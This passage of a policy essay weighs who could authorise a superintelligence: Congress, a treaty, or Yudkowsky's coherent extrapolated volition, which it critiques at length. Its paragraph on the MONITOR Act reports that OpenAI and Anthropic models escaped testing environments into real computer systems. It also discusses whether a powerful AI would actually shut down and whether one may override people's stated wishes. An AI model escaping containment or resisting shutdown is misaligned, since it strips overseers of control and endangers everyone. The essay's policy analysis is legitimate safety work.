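A legislature can at least enforce its decisions. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed with Coxon's concerns, and later that month he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

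Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval before a developer released an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Neither bill had become law by 4 December. Approval before release would work well for a model that is dangerous only because of what its users might do with it, but it would come too late for one that could escape during testing. Fortune reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models, which were far from superintelligent, had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems.

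Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes intervening earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

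The wait would reduce the risk only a little. Even if the risk fell throughout the wait by 70% a year, the fastest rate in Bostrom's models, a 10% risk would still be between about 7.4% and 8.2% at the end.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, for example through rules that only the biggest can afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable whenever a company proposes its own regulator, and evaluators who depend on a company for access, and perhaps for their next job, might go easy on it. But Amodei aims his rules at the leading companies, including his own, and blocking their training runs would help the competitors behind them. The charge also doesn't apply to Sanders and Casar, because a company gets no advantage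 from a law that bans its product.

If Congress passed one of these laws, it would represent only Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity, and it would represent even them imperfectly. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. Some 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. The title is a little unfair, since people may care about a danger but doubt that politicians can do anything about it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Whatever the reason, few people vote on this question, so winning an election doesn't give a politician permission to take the risk.

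The 96% of humanity living outside the United States has no vote in Congress. If Congress forbids American companies to build a superintelligence, it stops its own citizens from endangering foreigners and hardly needs their permission, although some of them may lose a hoped-for cure. It would need their permission to license a launch, so a national legislature has much better authority to refuse the risk than to accept it.

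Answers also change over time. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among American liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it barely moved, from 45% to 44%. If AI becomes a party issue, one Congress may well reverse the previous one's decisions, but it couldn't undo a launch that the previous one had allowed.

### An international agreement

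A treaty could represent more people. In Bryson Gillette's survey, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and then technology companies. Scientists can estimate the risk, but how much risk is worth taking for longer lives depends on what people want, and nobody elects scientific organisations to decide that.

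Governments would sign MIRI's draft treaty, beginning with the United States and China. Those two countries have about a fifth of the world's population, and the Chinese cannot vote their government out. Most people would have no part in the first agreement, and many would have no real say even if every government joined.

The signatories would also need a voting rule. One vote for each country would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much influence as India. Votes in proportion to population would let a handful of large countries outvote nearly everyone else. The European Union combines the two for many decisions, requiring the support of 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population. Applied worldwide, that rule could allow a launch opposed by governments representing 2.9 billion people. A higher threshold would protect more of them, but, as with universal vetoes,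 a few people could then deny everyone else a nearly safe machine.

An agreement to hold back would be easier to start, because it can begin with the few countries able to build a superintelligence, and they would mainly be limiting themselves. An agreement to launch one would need support from nearly every country, because if it went wrong, people would die even in countries that had no ability to build it.

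No treaty can collect signatures from small children, or from people who haven't been born. Someone has to judge what they would want.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed to let a machine make that judgement, and to make it for everybody. He explained coherent extrapolated volition with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is really in box B. Handing Fred box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. An AI built on this principle would work roughly as follows:

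1. It models people in enough detail to predict what they would want if they knew more and thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.
2. It keeps track of how reliable each prediction is. A person's extrapolated wishes may be unpredictable, may contradict one another, or may be so remote that the person of today couldn't understand them.
3. It looks for wishes that agree. This isn't a simple majority vote, because a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. If only strength counted, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about.
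4. It acts on the wishes that agree, and may begin by replacing itself with a different system that people would prefer.

Yudkowsky called this an "initial dynamic", meaning a starting point rather than a permanent government. Before he finished the essay, he changed his mind about some of the rules for weighing wishes because he feared they would make the starting point too hard to replace.

Three of his stated aims address the objection that a few programmers would be deciding for humanity. The first was to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny. He wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The second was to keep humankind ultimately in charge, with people voting directly once they were wise enough not to regret the results. The third was to avoid giving anyone a reason to fight over who programs the machine.

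For this last aim, he asked what advice he would give to members of al-Qaeda who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He wouldn't want them to build in their scripture any more than they would want him to build in his atheism. Each side could advise the other to doubt its own values and consult all of humanity, so he took that advice himself. The test is fair, and consulting humanity is a great improvement on his 1998 plan, in which the machine would have obeyed a universal morality whether or not any human agreed with it.

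The proposal also includes people whom parliaments and treaties leave out. A Kenyan farmer or a political prisoner would count as much as an American senator. Future people would count only as far as people alive today would care about them, though most elections give them even less weight.

The wishes might not agree, though Yudkowsky expected them to agree more than people's present opinions do, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes. He also thought that two peoples' hatred of each other would cancel out, while the wishes of those who love everyone would add up. But hatreds cancel only between groups of similar strength, so very little would cancel if 95% of people despised the other 5%.

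He admitted that if 80% of humanity remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to prevent this by writing in a list of rights, because he thought he would get at least three out of ten wrong and that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. A member of a small minority might reasonably want the list even with those mistakes.

If humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, the AI was supposed to shut down safely, perhaps after trying another reasonable definition of "want", rather than force an answer. This is the right rule for a proxy, who should not treat silence as consent. Whether a very powerful machine would actually stop is an engineering question, and Yudkowsky says almost nothing in his essay about how to build one.

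A deeper problem is that predicting someone's agreement isn't the same as getting it. Yudkowsky accepted this when the proxy was human. He held that if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He made an exception for the AI because humans extrapolate badly and have evolved to meddle in one another's lives. Better predictions would make the AI's claims about Fred more credible, but they wouldn't explain why those claims should override what Fred says.

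Yudkowsky's best reply is that giving people as they are now a veto would also block moral progress. The America of 2000, including the end of slavery, would have horrified many Americans of 1800. He was sure that something about even a very good future would horrify us too. This is a strong reason not to let people today control the future forever, but a weaker reason to ignore people who are asked to risk dying this year, since they may fully understand that choice.

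Developers also can't use coherent extrapolated volition to get permission to launch it. Only the finished machine could work out what humanity would want, so they would have to build it before they knew whether humanity would want them to. If they made a technical mistake, the machine might kill everyone before it had worked out what anyone wanted. Yudkowsky's own example is an AI trained to make people smile that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and said that people could assign the moral responsibility to the Singularity Institute and its donors, but accepting responsibility for a risk doesn't give them permission to take it.

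He did propose some limits on the programmers at the last step. They could switch the machine off before the process became irrevocable, but they couldn't steer it. They might try about three definitions of what humanity wants, but not sixteen, because trying many would let them pick the result they liked. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. These rules would limit how much the programmers could shape the future, but one person or a small team would still give the final approval.

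Coherent extrapolated volition is compatible with asking actual people first. Before switching the machine on, its makers could publish the method and their estimate of the risk, and ask people, through their governments or directly, whether to go ahead. The people the machine might kill would then have decided whether to start it, and coherent extrapolated volition would govern what it did afterwards.
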